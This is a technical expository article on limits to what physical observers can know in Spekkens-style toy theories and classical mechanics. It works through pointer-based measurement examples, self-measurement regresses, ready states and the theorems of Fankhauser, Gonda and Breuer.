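In Spekkens's toy theory, measurements must disturb the system, or the principle would fail. *Spekkens's toy theory as a category of processes* (Coecke and Edwards, 2011) gives a simple example. An observer knows that a system is in state 1 or state 3, and then measures whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. If the answer is {1, 2}, the observer can infer that the state was 1. The principle doesn't allow the observer to know the state that precisely after the measurement, so the theory assumes that the measurement leaves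 the system in state 1 or moves it to state 2, with equal probability.

Nomic toy theory explains the random disturbance that Spekkens' theory has to assume. *A complete graphical calculus for Spekkens' toy bit theory* (Backens and Duman, 2014) describes the four states using two variables that can each be 0 or 1. If these are a position and a momentum, states 1 to 4 are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The observer in the example starts out knowing that the momentum is 0, and its question is a measurement of position. In nomic toy theory, this measurement adds the pointer's hidden momentum to the object's momentum, modulo 2. The object stays in state 1 if the hidden momentum is 0 and moves to state 2 if it is 1. The disturbance is thus a deterministic push of unknown size, and its probabilities match those in Spekkens' theory if both values of the hidden momentum are equally likely.

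The theorem reproduces a later, stricter version of the original principle. Spekkens (2014), in *Quasi-quantization*, replaced the original with a restriction he called classical complementarity, under which an observer can know a set of linear quantities together only if their mutual Poisson brackets vanish. The two restrictions are equivalent for variables with two values but differ for variables with three, because the original principle only limits how many quantities an observer can know, while classical complementarity also limits which ones. For example, the pair q₁ + q₂ and p₁ + p₂ makes up half of the four independent quantities of two particles, so the original principle allows it. Its bracket is 2, which is 0 modulo 2 but not modulo 3, so classical complementarity excludes the pair when the variables have three values. From here on, "knowledge-balance limit" means the stricter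 version.

Spekkens also exempts what an observer learns about a moment by combining information gathered before and after it. The agent with two pointers learned the object's state in the middle this way, so his postulate permits that knowledge too.

### How much the theorem derives

In *Reconstruction of Gaussian quantum mechanics from Liouville mechanics with an epistemic restriction*, Bartlett, Rudolph and Spekkens (2011) imposed a limit on knowledge modeled on the uncertainty principle and obtained a large part of quantum mechanics from it. They suggested that such a limit should be derivable from the dynamical laws, because those laws should determine what one physical system can know about another. Fankhauser and colleagues carry out such a derivation for a different limit, the one in Spekkens' toy theory.

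The limit depends on an assumption about the agent as well as on the laws. The agent's record is a Poisson variable by definition, and the proof uses this twice, once to say that the entries of the final record have bracket 0 and once to say the same of the starting positions. The theorem then shows that, under these laws, an agent that can read only a Poisson half of itself can learn only Poisson variables of other things.

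Spekkens makes a related point about theories in which matter interacts with electromagnetic fields. If two things can interact and there is a limit on what observers can know about one, a similar limit must apply to the other, or observers could use the second to learn more about the first. On this view, a limit has to apply everywhere or nowhere. The theorem shows one way that a limit on one thing can lead to a limit on another.

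I think this is still progress. It replaces a general postulate about knowledge with an assumption about what kind of physical quantity a record can be, and we may be able to find reasons for that assumption. Fankhauser and colleagues prove that an interaction can copy a variable into a second, blank system if and only if the variable is a Poisson variable. A memory that nothing could copy wouldn't be much use, which gives some reason to expect records to be Poisson variables. But the proof assumes that the blank system starts in one of the states of partial knowledge that Spekkens' theory allows, so it doesn't independently support the restriction. Gonda and colleagues found in the sequel that other kinds of record and ready state lead to other limits.

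### Does the limit apply to ordinary classical mechanics?

In traditional accounts of classical mechanics, an observer can record both position and momentum with arbitrary precision. Fankhauser and colleagues argue that these accounts assume the observer knows the apparatus's initial momentum. In the example with two pointers, an agent that knew A's momentum was 2 could subtract it from the second reading and conclude that the object had started at (3, 7). If it also knew B's momentum was 4, it could work out that the object ended at (5, 3).

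The reply is right about exact values, but the agent can reach arbitrary precision with much less than exact knowledge of the apparatus, because it can weaken the interaction. If the pointer moves by kq instead of q, for some small number k, the brackets require the object's momentum to change by only −kP. An agent that reads its record perfectly and knows that the pointer started at exactly 0 can still recover q by dividing the reading by k. Suppose the agent knows only that the pointer's momentum P lies between −1000 and 1000, perhaps because it knows a limit on the pointer's energy. If k is one millionth, the object's momentum changes by at most 0.001. Two such measurements, one of momentum and then one of position, give the agent the object's complete state to within 0.001, both at the start and at the end.

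This doesn't contradict the theorem, in which the hidden momentum can have any value whatsoever. But it shows that the theorem relies on having no bound on the hidden momentum at all, at least when positions and momenta vary continuously. (On the three-valued grid, there is no such thing as a very weak interaction.)

An agent that is also unsure of the pointer's starting position faces a trade-off. If it knows the position to within ε and the momentum to within δ, its error about q can be as large as ε/k and the push on the object as large as kδ. A weaker interaction reduces the push but increases the error, and the product of these two limits is εδ for any k. The agent's knowledge of its own pointer therefore limits how well it can do with this kind of measurement. The uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the corresponding product in quantum mechanics, but classical mechanics has no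 such minimum.

The limit also depends on the restriction to linear dynamics. Bartlett and colleagues note that systems whose energy isn't quadratic are easy to produce, and some of the interactions they allow would let an agent get around the limit even if its hidden momentum had no bound.

Suppose the pointer moves by h(q), where h is a staircase function that is flat between whole numbers and rises steeply near each of them. In Hamiltonian mechanics, the push on the object is −P times the slope of h at q. For an object at position 3.4, the slope is 0, so the pointer moves by 3 and the object's momentum doesn't change, no matter how large P is. A second pointer can measure the momentum in the same way. If the object starts at (3.4, 7.6), the agent records 3 and 7, and the object's state doesn't change. The agent has learned that the position is between 3 and 4 and the momentum between 7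 and 8, which is true both before and after the measurement.

With smaller steps, the agent can narrow these ranges as much as it likes. The method fails when the position or momentum lies on one of the steep parts, where the push can be very large. The agent can recognize a failure because the reading then falls between two steps, and it can make failures rarer by making the steep parts narrower. This method never gives it exact values for both quantities. But for most states of the object, classical mechanics as a whole allows the agent to learn both to any accuracy it chooses, even if it knows nothing about its own momentum.

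## What happens when an agent measures its own hidden variables?

In nomic toy theory, an agent that measures an object also pushes it, by an amount equal to the agent's own hidden momentum. If the agent knew that momentum, it could subtract the push and apparently work out the object's complete state. The obvious proposal is for the agent to measure its own momentum first.

Fankhauser and colleagues consider this proposal for an agent that measures an object's momentum with one pointer, A₁, and then its position with another, A₂. To undo A₁'s push on the object's position, the agent uses a third pointer, A₃, to measure A₁'s momentum in advance. But A₃'s own hidden momentum shifts A₁'s position by an unknown amount. A₁ then no longer starts from a known position, so its reading no longer reveals the object's momentum. The agent could add further pointers to measure the earlier ones, but each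 would bring another unknown momentum. Fankhauser and colleagues conclude that this infinite regress never yields reliable knowledge of the relevant quantities.

The agent might escape the regress with a cleverer arrangement, such as pointers that measure each other in a loop, so the regress alone wouldn't show that the proposal fails. Fankhauser and colleagues therefore also appeal to their theorem that an agent can learn only Poisson variables of an object. The theorem covers any number of pointers, which together form one agent whose record is all their positions. It also covers any reversible interaction between this agent and the object, including one that begins with the pointers acting only on each other. Measuring A₁'s momentum is therefore the first part of a longer measurement, and the theorem applies to that whole measurement.

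So the agent can't get past the limit by measuring itself. The theorem doesn't cover what the agent learns about itself or gives up in the process.

### An example with three pointers

The calculations from here on are original to this reference, but they use the two measurement matrices from the appendix to Fankhauser and colleagues' paper. The matrix for measuring momentum acts on the pointer's position and momentum, followed by those of the thing it measures:

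[[1, 0, 0, 1], [0, 1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 1, 0], [0, 0, 0, 1]]

Each position increases by the other system's momentum. The position measurement is the same as before and subtracts the pointer's momentum from the target's.

Suppose the object starts at position 3 with momentum 7. The agent knows that all three pointers start at position 0, but it doesn't know their momenta, which are 2, 4 and 5.

| Time | Object | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ |
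|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 7) | (0, 2) | (0, 4) | (0, 5) |
| After A₃ measures A₁'s momentum | (3, 7) | (5, 2) | (0, 4) | (2, 5) |
| After A₁ measures the object's momentum | (5, 7) | (12, 2) | (0, 4) | (2, 5) |
| After A₂ measures the object's position | (5, 3) | (12, 2) | (5, 4) | (2, 5) |

After the first measurement, A₃ reads 2, which is A₁'s momentum. A₁ reads 5, and since it started at 0, the agent can conclude that A₃'s momentum is 5. It now knows the complete state of both pointers. (In terms of the general criterion for self-knowledge, the ready state left two quantities open and the record now contains both.)

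There is no regress at this stage, because the two pointers have measured each other. The interaction is symmetric, so we could equally say that A₁ measured A₃'s momentum. A₂'s momentum is still hidden, but the agent could pair A₂ with a fourth pointer in the same way. An agent made of such pairs could know its entire state.

When the agent uses A₁ to measure the object, A₁'s reading goes from 5 to 12. To find the object's momentum, the agent would have to subtract the 5, but that value was recorded only as A₁'s position, which the measurement has changed.

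At the end, the pointers A₁, A₂ and A₃ read 12, 5 and 2. The agent can correct A₂'s reading by subtracting A₃'s, and conclude that the object started at position 5 − 2 = 3. However, A₁'s reading of 12 is the sum of the object's momentum and A₃'s momentum. The three readings would be the same whether these were 7 and 5, 10 and 2, or 12 and 0.

Without A₃, the final readings would have been 7 and 5. The agent would have learned that the object's momentum was 7, but not where the object started. By measuring itself, the agent learned where the object started instead of its momentum.

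With only A₁ and A₂, the agent can work out that the object was at (5, 7) between the two measurements. With A₃, it knows that the object's position was first 3 and then 5, but it doesn't know the object's momentum at any time.

Poisson brackets explain why A₃'s momentum has to get into A₁'s reading. If we keep the pointers' starting positions Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ as symbols instead of setting them to 0, the two results are:

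- A₁'s final reading: p + P₃ + Q₁
- A₂'s final reading minus A₃'s: q + Q₂ − Q₃

Both quantities come from the final positions of pointers, so their Poisson bracket must be 0. The object contributes {p, q} = −1, and A₃ contributes {P₃, −Q₃} = 1. Without P₃ in the first line, nothing would cancel the −1. Because the agent uses A₃'s position to correct its value for q, the laws require A₃'s momentum to obscure p.

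### Why the agent can't just remember the number

The agent knew the number 5 before it used A₁. An outside observer who had written down the 5 could subtract it from 12 at the end, and would then know both the object's position and its momentum. Couldn't the agent remember the 5 too?

Remembering the number means copying it into another part of the agent's record, and copying is a physical interaction. Suppose the agent has a fourth pointer, A₄, which starts at position 0 with a hidden momentum of 1. After A₃ has measured A₁, the agent copies A₁'s position into A₄:

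| Time | Object | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After A₃ measures A₁'s momentum | (3, 7) | (5, 2) | (0, 4) | (2, 5) | (0, 1) |
| After A₄ copies A₁'s position | (3, 7) | (5, 1) | (0, 4) | (2, 5) | (5, 1) |
| After A₁ measures the object's momentum | (4, 7) | (12, 1) | (0, 4) | (2, 5) | (5, 1) |
| After A₂ measures the object's position | (4, 3) | (12, 1) | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (5, 1) |

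A₄ has stored the 5, so the agent can work out that the object's momentum was 12 − 5 = 7. But the copying reduced A₁'s momentum from 2 to 1, and A₃ still reads 2. If the agent subtracts A₃'s reading from A₂'s, it gets 4 − 2 = 2 for the object's starting position, which was 3. It can't correct the error without knowing A₄'s momentum. The agent knows the object's momentum but not its starting position, as it did with two pointers.

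Copying the 5 from A₃'s momentum instead doesn't help, because A₄ would then shift A₃'s position by an unknown amount, and A₃ would no longer show A₁'s momentum.

The agent could use a fifth pointer to measure A₄'s momentum before the copying. It could then correct the object's position again, but A₄ would no longer start blank, so the agent would lose the object's momentum. If a sixth pointer saved A₄'s new starting position, the agent would recover the object's momentum but could no longer correct its position. The regress that Fankhauser and colleagues describe therefore alternates, with the agent gaining one of the two facts and losing the other each time it adds a pointer in this way.

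An agent can measure its own momentum without a second pointer. If A₁ drifts for one step before the agent uses it, its position becomes 2, the same as its momentum, and the agent again knows A₁'s complete state. When A₁ then measures the object's momentum, it moves to 9 and shifts the object to position 5. The agent can't determine the object's starting position or momentum from final readings of 9 and 5, because both are too high by the same unknown amount, A₁'s momentum. Subtracting one reading from the other cancels that amount, so the agent can tell that q − p was 5 − 9 = −4.

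| What the agent does before measuring the object | Final readings, in order from A₁ | What it learns about the object's starting state |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7, 5 | p = 7 |
| Lets A₁ drift for one step | 9, 5 | q − p = −4 |
| Measures A₁'s momentum with A₃ | 12, 5, 2 | q = 3 |
| Does the same, then copies A₁'s position into A₄ | 12, 4, 2, 5 | p = 7 |

The theorem allows the agent only one such fact about a single particle, but self-measurement can change which fact it gets.

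As with measurements of an object, the agent can get around these results with a weak interaction if it knows a bound on the right hidden momentum, which here is only A₄'s. If it copies A₁'s position into A₄ weakly enough, it learns the object's momentum exactly and the object's starting position as accurately as it likes, even if the other three pointers' momenta are unbounded. One memory cell with a known momentum bound is therefore enough to stop the regress in practice, provided that the agent can read its record perfectly.

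### Knowing a pointer's state and being able to use it

In their verbal argument, Fankhauser and colleagues are right that A₃ prevents A₁ from revealing the object's momentum, but they omit that the agent can then learn the object's starting position, which was the purpose of the self-measurement. Their remark about the regress is also too strong if we take it to mean that an agent can never know its own momentum. In the example, the agent knows the complete states of A₁ and A₃ after a single interaction, and it keeps this knowledge as long as it leaves them alone. The regress appears only when the agent tries to use them to learn both the position and momentum of an object it has no prior information about.

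Gonda and colleagues later prove that an agent faces no limit if it has pointers whose complete starting states are fixed in advance, even though its record still consists only of positions. Such an agent would know A₁'s momentum from the start and could subtract it from A₂'s reading.

After A₃'s measurement, the agent knows just as precisely that A₁ is at (5, 2), but it can't get the same benefit, because this knowledge is in the record, which the agent changes when it uses the pointer. In the theorem by Gonda and colleagues, the pointer's starting state is instead part of the agent's background knowledge, which the model doesn't require the agent to store anywhere.

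The agent can physically cancel A₁'s momentum instead of correcting for it afterwards, but this doesn't solve the problem. After the two pointers have measured each other, the laws allow an interaction that reduces A₁'s momentum by A₃'s position and A₃'s momentum by A₁'s position. The interaction energy is the product of the two positions. A₁ goes from (5, 2) to (5, 0), and A₃ goes from (2, 5) to (2, 0). The agent can bring both momenta to zero this way whatever their hidden values were.

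A₁ can now measure the object's momentum without disturbing the object, which stays at position 3, and A₂ later reads 3. But A₁ again moves from 5 to 12 and the agent again loses the 5, so the agent still can't tell what the object's momentum was. Before the self-measurement, A₁ had a known position and an unknown momentum, so it would have given a clear reading but pushed the object by an unknown amount.

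To escape the limit, the agent would also have to bring A₁'s position to zero. It knows that A₁ is at 5, so it would have to move A₁ back by 5. In a different run the reading might be 6, and it would have to move A₁ back by 6. A process that did this for every reading would send many different states of A₁ to the same state. This could still be possible if the differences survived somewhere else, such as in A₃. If we only count unknown quantities, two hidden momenta could become an unknown position and an unknown momentum of A₃, leaving A₁ at exactly (0, 0).

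The agent can find out exactly what state A₁ is in, but it can't put A₁ into an exact state chosen in advance, such as (0, 0). If A₁ always ended at (0, 0) whatever the hidden momenta were, its final position and momentum would both have to be combinations of the pointers' starting positions, which are the only quantities the agent knows to be zero. Any two such combinations have bracket 0 with each other, but a pointer's position and momentum must have bracket 1.

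Hausmann, Nurgalieva and del Rio found a related restriction in *Toys can't play* (2022), which models agents' memories as physical systems in Spekkens' toy theory. An agent in that theory can't prepare arbitrary states conditional on other information, and they suggest one could interpret this as a limit on the agent's free choice. In the example here, the limit is partial. The agent can use its record to set both hidden momenta to zero, but not to reset a pointer completely.

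This kind of self-knowledge is still useful. An agent that knows A₁ is at (5, 2) can predict where A₁ will drift and choose which fact about the object to know.

### Measuring oneself afterwards

The agent can put off this choice until it has finished measuring the object. Suppose it measures the object with A₁ and A₂ alone. The object ends at (5, 3), A₁ at (7, 2) and A₂ at (5, 4), and the agent knows that the object's momentum was 7. If it now measures A₁'s momentum with A₃, A₁ moves to 12 and A₃ to 2. The final readings are 12, 5 and 2, the same as when the agent measured itself first. The agent now knows that the object started at position 3, but no longer knows what its momentum was.

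Nothing happened to the object during this last step. The agent learned something about the object's past and forgot something else purely by interacting with itself.

This is possible because the first two measurements had already left the object's complete starting state in the agent. The object's momentum, 7, was A₁'s position. Its starting position was A₂'s position, 5, minus A₁'s momentum, 2. The missing information was in the agent's own hidden part, and the agent could move it into its record only by losing some of what the record already contained. An observer who could read A₁'s momentum and the positions of A₁ and A₂ would have known the object's starting position and momentum at once.

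## Would full access to its own state free an observer from the limit?

In the last example, an observer who could read A₁'s momentum as well as the pointers' positions would have known the object's complete starting state. So it seems that an agent could escape the knowledge-balance limit if it could read all of its own state. Fankhauser and colleagues remarked in their original paper that agents with direct access to their own states "would be able to break the epistemic horizon".

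Gonda and colleagues examined this claim in the sequel and found that whether it holds depends on what the agent wants to learn. An agent that can read its entire state can learn everything about an object's past. If it also has a suitable ready state, it can learn everything about the object's present. But it can measure both the object's position and momentum without changing them only if its pointers start in completely known states, and an agent with such pointers doesn't need to read its entire state.

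### Records, ready states and kinds of learning

Gonda and colleagues keep the laws of nomic toy theory fixed and vary three other things, with three options for each.

The agent's record can be trivial, partial or complete. A trivial record never changes. A partial record covers a Poisson half of the agent's state, such as all its positions. A complete record is the agent's entire state.

The ready state has the same three options. A trivial ready state rules nothing out, so it is equivalent to having none. With a partial ready state, the quantities the agent knows at the start have Poisson bracket 0 with one another. For example, the agent may know that its pointers start at position 0 but not know their momenta. With a complete ready state, it knows both the positions and the momenta.

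The agent can try to retrodict, to predict or to make a repeatable measurement. A measurement is repeatable if everything the agent learns about the object's earlier state is still true of the object afterwards. A second agent that immediately repeated the measurement would then get the same result.

There are 27 combinations. In nine of them the record is trivial and the agent learns nothing. The results for the other 18 are as follows, where "half" means that the agent faces the knowledge-balance limit:

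| Record | Ready state | Retrodiction | Prediction | Repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | None | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| Partial | Partial | Half | Half | Half |
| Partial | Complete | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Complete | None | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Complete | Partial | Everything | Everything | Half |
| Complete | Complete | Everything | Everything | Everything |

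These results assume that the agent initially knows nothing about the object and is as large as it needs to be.

More formally, let b be the object's starting state and v the ready system's starting state, which is in the permitted set V. After the interaction, the record is ε(b, v) and the object's state is β(b, v), and both are linear. Changing the starting states by a pair (b, v) doesn't change the record if ε(b, v) = 0. Across all such pairs, the values of b are the differences the agent can't detect in the object's past state, and the values of β(b, v) are those it can't detect in the object's present state. Let L be the quantities that the agent retrodicts. The measurement is repeatable if L(β(b, v)) = L(b) for every b and every v in V.

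### Taking over the object's state

An agent that can read all of itself doesn't need a ready state to learn an object's past, because it can swap states with the object. If the object starts at (3, 7) and a pointer at (0, 2), the swap leaves the object at (0, 2) and the pointer at (3, 7).

An agent with a partial record reads only the 3. It could transform the pointer's state after the swap to read the old momentum or any other Poisson variable instead, but nothing more. Fankhauser and colleagues found the same limit for agents with a partial ready state, so giving up the ready state does not reduce what an agent can retrodict. An ordinary position measurement is useless if the pointer could have started anywhere, because it adds the object's position to the pointer's. A swap avoids this problem by replacing the pointer's position with the object's.

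The object loses its own state in the process. A second agent that made the same swap with another pointer would read 0 and 2, which are unrelated to 3 and 7.

An agent doesn't gain a ready state by being able to read its whole state. The first agent could have read (0, 2) from its pointer before the swap, but it would no longer have that reading. It would still have a ready state, because a ready state is background knowledge.

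Without a ready state, as we saw, an agent cannot learn anything about the object's present state from any interaction. It therefore cannot make a repeatable measurement either, since the result of such a measurement has to be true of the object afterwards.

### Reading the size of the push

With a partial ready state, an agent that can read all of itself can also learn the object's present state. Gonda and colleagues prove this with a predicting interaction, which disturbs the object and the record together. (They credit Google's AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro with suggesting the construction.) For a single particle, one version of this interaction is the familiar measurement with two pointers, in which A measures the object's momentum and B then measures its position:

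| Time | Object | Pointer A | Pointer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (3, 7) | (0, 2) | (0, 4) |
| After | (5, 3) | (7, 2) | (5, 4) |

An agent that reads only positions gets 7 and 5, so it knows that the object's momentum was 7 and its position is now 5. An agent that reads everything also gets the pointers' momenta, 2 and 4, which are the sizes of the two pushes. It can work out that the object started at position 5 − 2 = 3 and ended with momentum 7 − 4 = 3, so it knows the object's complete state before and after the measurement.

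Gonda and colleagues explain the prediction in terms of common causes. For example, A's momentum affects where the object ends up and is also part of the agent's record, so the record is correlated with the object's final position. The disturbance is useful to this agent because the agent can read what caused the disturbance.

The agent has much less control over the object than knowledge of it. Suppose it wants the object always to end with momentum 0, at a position that it can read from its record. This seems a modest request from an agent that can already learn both numbers, but the laws don't allow it:

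- If the object's final momentum is always 0, it must be a combination of the pointers' starting positions, because those are the only quantities known to be 0.
- If the record determines the object's final position, then that position minus some quantity of the agent's is always 0, so this difference is also a combination of starting positions.
- Two combinations of starting positions have bracket 0. But the bracket of the object's final momentum with the difference is −1, because the agent's quantity belongs to another system and contributes nothing.

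The agent can fix the object's position in advance by swapping the object's state with that of a pointer at position 0, but it then has no information about the object's momentum. Or it can use the predicting interaction to learn both values without having chosen either.

### Why the agent can't leave the object as it was

The measurement with two pointers isn't repeatable. The first agent found (3, 7), but a second agent that made the same measurement straight afterwards would conclude that the object had been at (5, 3). The first agent can predict the second agent's result.

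Gonda and colleagues prove that no other interaction avoids this problem (Theorem 3.8). If an agent has a complete record and a partial ready state, it can learn a set of quantities by a repeatable measurement if and only if they form a Poisson variable. For example, it can measure the object's position repeatably, because the usual position measurement changes only the momentum, but it can't measure position and momentum together repeatably.

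The agent knows how far it pushed the object, so it could try to push it back. To raise the object's momentum from 3 to 7, it has to add B's momentum, which is 4. The same interaction subtracts the object's position from B's reading, which goes from 5 to 0. To return the object from position 5 to 3, the agent has to subtract A's momentum, which is 2. This also subtracts the object's momentum, now 7 again, from A's reading, which becomes 0 too. The object is back at position 3 and momentum 7, but the agent no longer has a record of either value.

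Copying the readings into memory first wouldn't help. The copying would change the pointers' momenta, and the agent would then push the object back by the wrong amounts.

The proof of the theorem starts like the proof for partial records. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the quantities that the agent learns. For each Lᵢ, the agent's final state contains some quantity

Fᵢ = Lᵢ + Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is a combination of the pointers' starting positions. (If Rᵢ contained a hidden starting momentum, the agent couldn't recover Lᵢ from Fᵢ.) When the record was partial, the brackets between these quantities Fᵢ were 0 because they were all positions. An agent with a complete record can combine positions and momenta, so this is no longer guaranteed.

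Repeatability fills the gap. The object must still have the same value of Lⱼ afterwards, whatever the hidden momenta were. Its final value is therefore

Lⱼ′ = Lⱼ + Tⱼ

where Tⱼ is also a combination of starting positions. Fᵢ belongs to the agent and Lⱼ′ to the object, so their bracket is 0. Because the interaction preserves brackets,

0 = {Fᵢ, Lⱼ′} = {Lᵢ, Lⱼ} + {Rᵢ, Tⱼ}

The last term is 0 because Rᵢ and Tⱼ contain only positions. Therefore {Lᵢ, Lⱼ} = 0, and the agent has learned a Poisson variable.

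The argument holds no matter which part of itself the agent can read, because it requires only that the agent and the object are different systems and that the quantities known at the start have bracket 0 with one another.

Fankhauser and colleagues' remark about breaking the limit concerned only retrodiction, and for retrodiction it is correct. They also argued that an agent that knew its own momentum could account for the disturbance. The agent with two pointers can do that, but the object has still been disturbed.

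According to Gonda and colleagues, the theorem limits an agent that wants to learn about the past and the future simultaneously. This seems too strong, since the agent with two pointers learns both (3, 7) and (5, 3) from one interaction. But it can't make the two states the same. This matters if the agent wants to monitor something without interfering with it or leave the original values for others to measure, but not if it only wants to know what the object will do next or what another observer will find.

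### A partial record with a complete ready state

The limit disappears if the agent knows the complete starting states of its pointers. If A and B both start at exactly (0, 0), the two-pointer measurement gives readings of 7 and 3, and the object stays at (3, 7) because both pushes are 0. The agent has to read only the pointers' positions. In the proof above, Rᵢ and Tⱼ could now contain momenta as well as positions, so their bracket could cancel {Lᵢ, Lⱼ}.

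Gonda and colleagues prove that an agent with a partial record and a complete ready state can retrodict an object's entire state (Theorem 3.3), and that it can do so repeatably. They use a different interaction, the full measurement, in which the pointers' starting positions push the object and their starting momenta alter the readings. If the pointers start at (0, 0), this also gives the correct readings and leaves the object alone. The two interactions go wrong in opposite ways if A and B start at position 0 with hidden momenta of 2 and 4:

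| Interaction | Object before | Object after | Pointer A after | Pointer B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pointer measurement | (3, 7) | (5, 3) | (7, 2) | (5, 4) |
| Full measurement | (3, 7) | (3, 7) | (3, 0) | (5, 0) |

The full measurement doesn't disturb the object, but A's reading is now the object's momentum minus 4, and B's reading is the object's position plus 2. Both pointers end with momentum 0 whatever their momenta were before, so even an agent that reads everything can't correct the readings and learns nothing about the object.

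An agent with a partial record also needs at least twice as many particles as the object. An object of n particles has 2n independent quantities, and the record needs room for all of them. Since the record covers only half of the agent's state, the agent needs at least 4n quantities, which requires at least 2n particles.

Research on copying in classical mechanics has led to the same number. *Limitations on Cloning in Classical Mechanics* (2010) considers a machine that turns a second system into a copy of an object, and proves that the machine's phase space must have at least as many dimensions as the object's. The copy and the machine together therefore need at least 4n dimensions.

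Copying may be further restricted outside the linear theory. *Phase spaces that cannot be cloned in classical mechanics* (2023) confirms that copying is possible for ordinary linear phase spaces, but proves that a system can be copied only if its phase space can be shrunk continuously to a point. A dial that turns all the way round doesn't meet this condition. An agent might still learn the dial's angle, because it needn't record the angle on another dial. It could use two pointers on straight scales to show the angle's sine and cosine.

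An agent with only partial access to itself can learn everything about another object. Gonda and colleagues resolve this apparent paradox by pointing to the difference in size between the two. Here the agent can also calculate its own present state from the starting states of its pointers and the object. In the example, it knows that both pointers still have momentum 0.

### How much does self-access contribute?

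Replacing a partial record with a complete one changes only three of the nine results for partial records. It removes the limit on retrodiction when the agent has no ready state or a partial one, and the limit on prediction when the ready state is partial. Full self-access does not help with prediction when the agent has no ready state.

Gonda and colleagues conclude that partial self-knowledge alone can't cause the limit in the original paper. That limit concerned retrodiction by agents whose record and ready state were both partial, and completing either one would remove it.

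For repeatable measurements with a nontrivial record, only the ready state matters. Gonda and colleagues leave open why, though part of the reason is visible in the proofs. With a partial ready state, repeatability requires the brackets to vanish whatever the agent can read. With a complete ready state, a partial record is already enough if the agent is large enough, so further self-access adds nothing.

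### Where could ready states come from?

If agents need ready states to learn anything about the present, it matters how they could get into those states. Gonda and colleagues no longer think an agent can do so by waiting until its position is 0, mainly because such a rule can conflict with the laws.

An example on the three-valued grid shows the conflict. Suppose a pointer measures an object's position if the pointer is at 0, and does nothing otherwise. Let the object be at (1, 0). If the pointer starts at (0, 0), it moves to (1, 0). If it starts at (1, 0), it stays there. Two different starting conditions lead to the same final state of the pointer and the object, which can't happen under a reversible law.

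Gonda and colleagues argue that a correct model of an agent that waits for the right position gives it no ready state and treats any waiting that the laws allow as part of the interaction. The original theorem still holds after this correction, because the limit on retrodiction with a partial record is the same with or without a partial ready state. However, an agent with no ready state can't make any informative repeatable measurements.

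No other process in the theory can create a ready state either, even one that discards part of the system, because every process can lead to every possible final state. A process also can't turn a partial ready state into a complete one. An agent can return a used pointer to position 0 by swapping the pointer's state with a fresh pointer's, but this uses up the fresh pointer.

Real instruments also depend on ready states, and the usual model of a measuring device, described in *A Non Idealised Account of Records*, includes one. The physicist David Wolpert distinguished memories that work like computers from those that work like photographs. According to *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021), the photographic kind needs initialization, and Wolpert argued that real initialization procedures increase total entropy. He used this to explain why such memories follow the thermodynamic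 arrow of time, though the 2021 paper expresses doubt that the second law of thermodynamics is enough to explain memory.

An agent could check that a pointer started at 0 by consulting a record made by an earlier instrument, but that instrument would also have needed a ready state, so each check pushes the assumption further into the past. One way to stop this regress is the past hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a state of low entropy, which Gonda and colleagues mention as a possible source of ready states. They add that in a deterministic world the universe had some exact initial state, and whatever remains open about a ready state may just reflect that nobody knows what that initial state was.

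They mention that sunlight supplies low-energy states and that evolution may favor systems whose records guide their behavior well. But they leave the question largely unanswered and treat the ready state as a working hypothesis. An agent can't prove this hypothesis by deduction, though it may find inductive evidence for it.

For example, the agent could measure an object's position with two pointers in succession. If both started at 0, their readings will agree. If they could have started anywhere, agreement would be a coincidence. Repeated agreement therefore supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because two pointers that both started at 5 would also agree.

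The proposed sources may also provide a more complete ready state than the knowledge-balance limit allows. A pointer on a spring that has lost nearly all its energy is almost at rest at the center, so its position and momentum are both close to 0, which is nearly a complete ready state. Small errors in that state affect the result, and *A Physical Perspective on Classical Cloning* (2018) likewise found that statistical noise corrupts a classical copy. But the errors can be very small. If the positions and momenta of both pointers start within 0.001 of 0, the two-pointer measurement gives the object's starting position to within 0.002 and its starting momentum to within 0.001, and it changes each of them by at most 0.001.

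Classical mechanics sets no minimum on a pointer's energy. Anyone defending the knowledge-balance limit in a classical world would have to explain why agents can get partial ready states but nothing close to complete ones. Gonda and colleagues acknowledge that the limit depends on only partial ready states being available, but a supply of low-energy states gives no reason to expect that restriction.

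## Which limits on self-knowledge hold whatever the laws are?

The knowledge-balance limit depends on the laws of nomic toy theory, and an agent can get around it using the nonlinear interactions of ordinary classical mechanics. Several physicists have looked for limits that hold whatever the laws are. Their arguments use very little physics, and most require only that the agent is one part of the world or that its answers are events in the world.

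### When the agent is part of what it measures

Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result covers classical and quantum systems, whether their laws are deterministic or random.

Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, restates the theorem in terms of restricted states. Each state s of the whole system determines a state of the agent, R(s), which is the restriction of s to the agent. The argument can then be reconstructed from two premises:

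- What the agent can tell about the whole system at a given time depends only on the agent's own state at that time.
- At least two possible states of the whole system, s and s′, restrict to the same state of the agent, so R(s) = R(s′). (This is the premise of proper inclusion.)

Any conclusion the agent draws about the whole system is a function f of its own state. That state is the same in s and s′, R(s) = R(s′), so f(R(s)) = f(R(s′)) and the agent reaches the same conclusion in both cases. A better instrument or a faster computer could change f, but no f can distinguish s from s′.

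For example, suppose the agent is a switch that can be up or down, and the rest of the system is a lamp that can be on or off, so the whole system has four states. Even if the agent can read its own state completely, a reading of "up" is consistent with two of these states, one with the lamp on and one with it off.

The agent can still learn about the lamp. Suppose the switch starts down, and an interaction then moves it up if the lamp is on. Only two combinations are possible afterward, down with off and up with on, and the agent can tell them apart. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires proper inclusion. The agent is still a smaller part of a larger system, but proper inclusion no longer holds for the states that remain possible, because the lamp can't vary while the switch stays the same.

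In this example, a ready state removed that freedom, but a law that merges states can do the same. If the lamp's state overwrote the switch's, only the same two combinations would remain, wherever the switch started. Under reversible laws with no ready state, all four combinations stay possible and the premise always holds.

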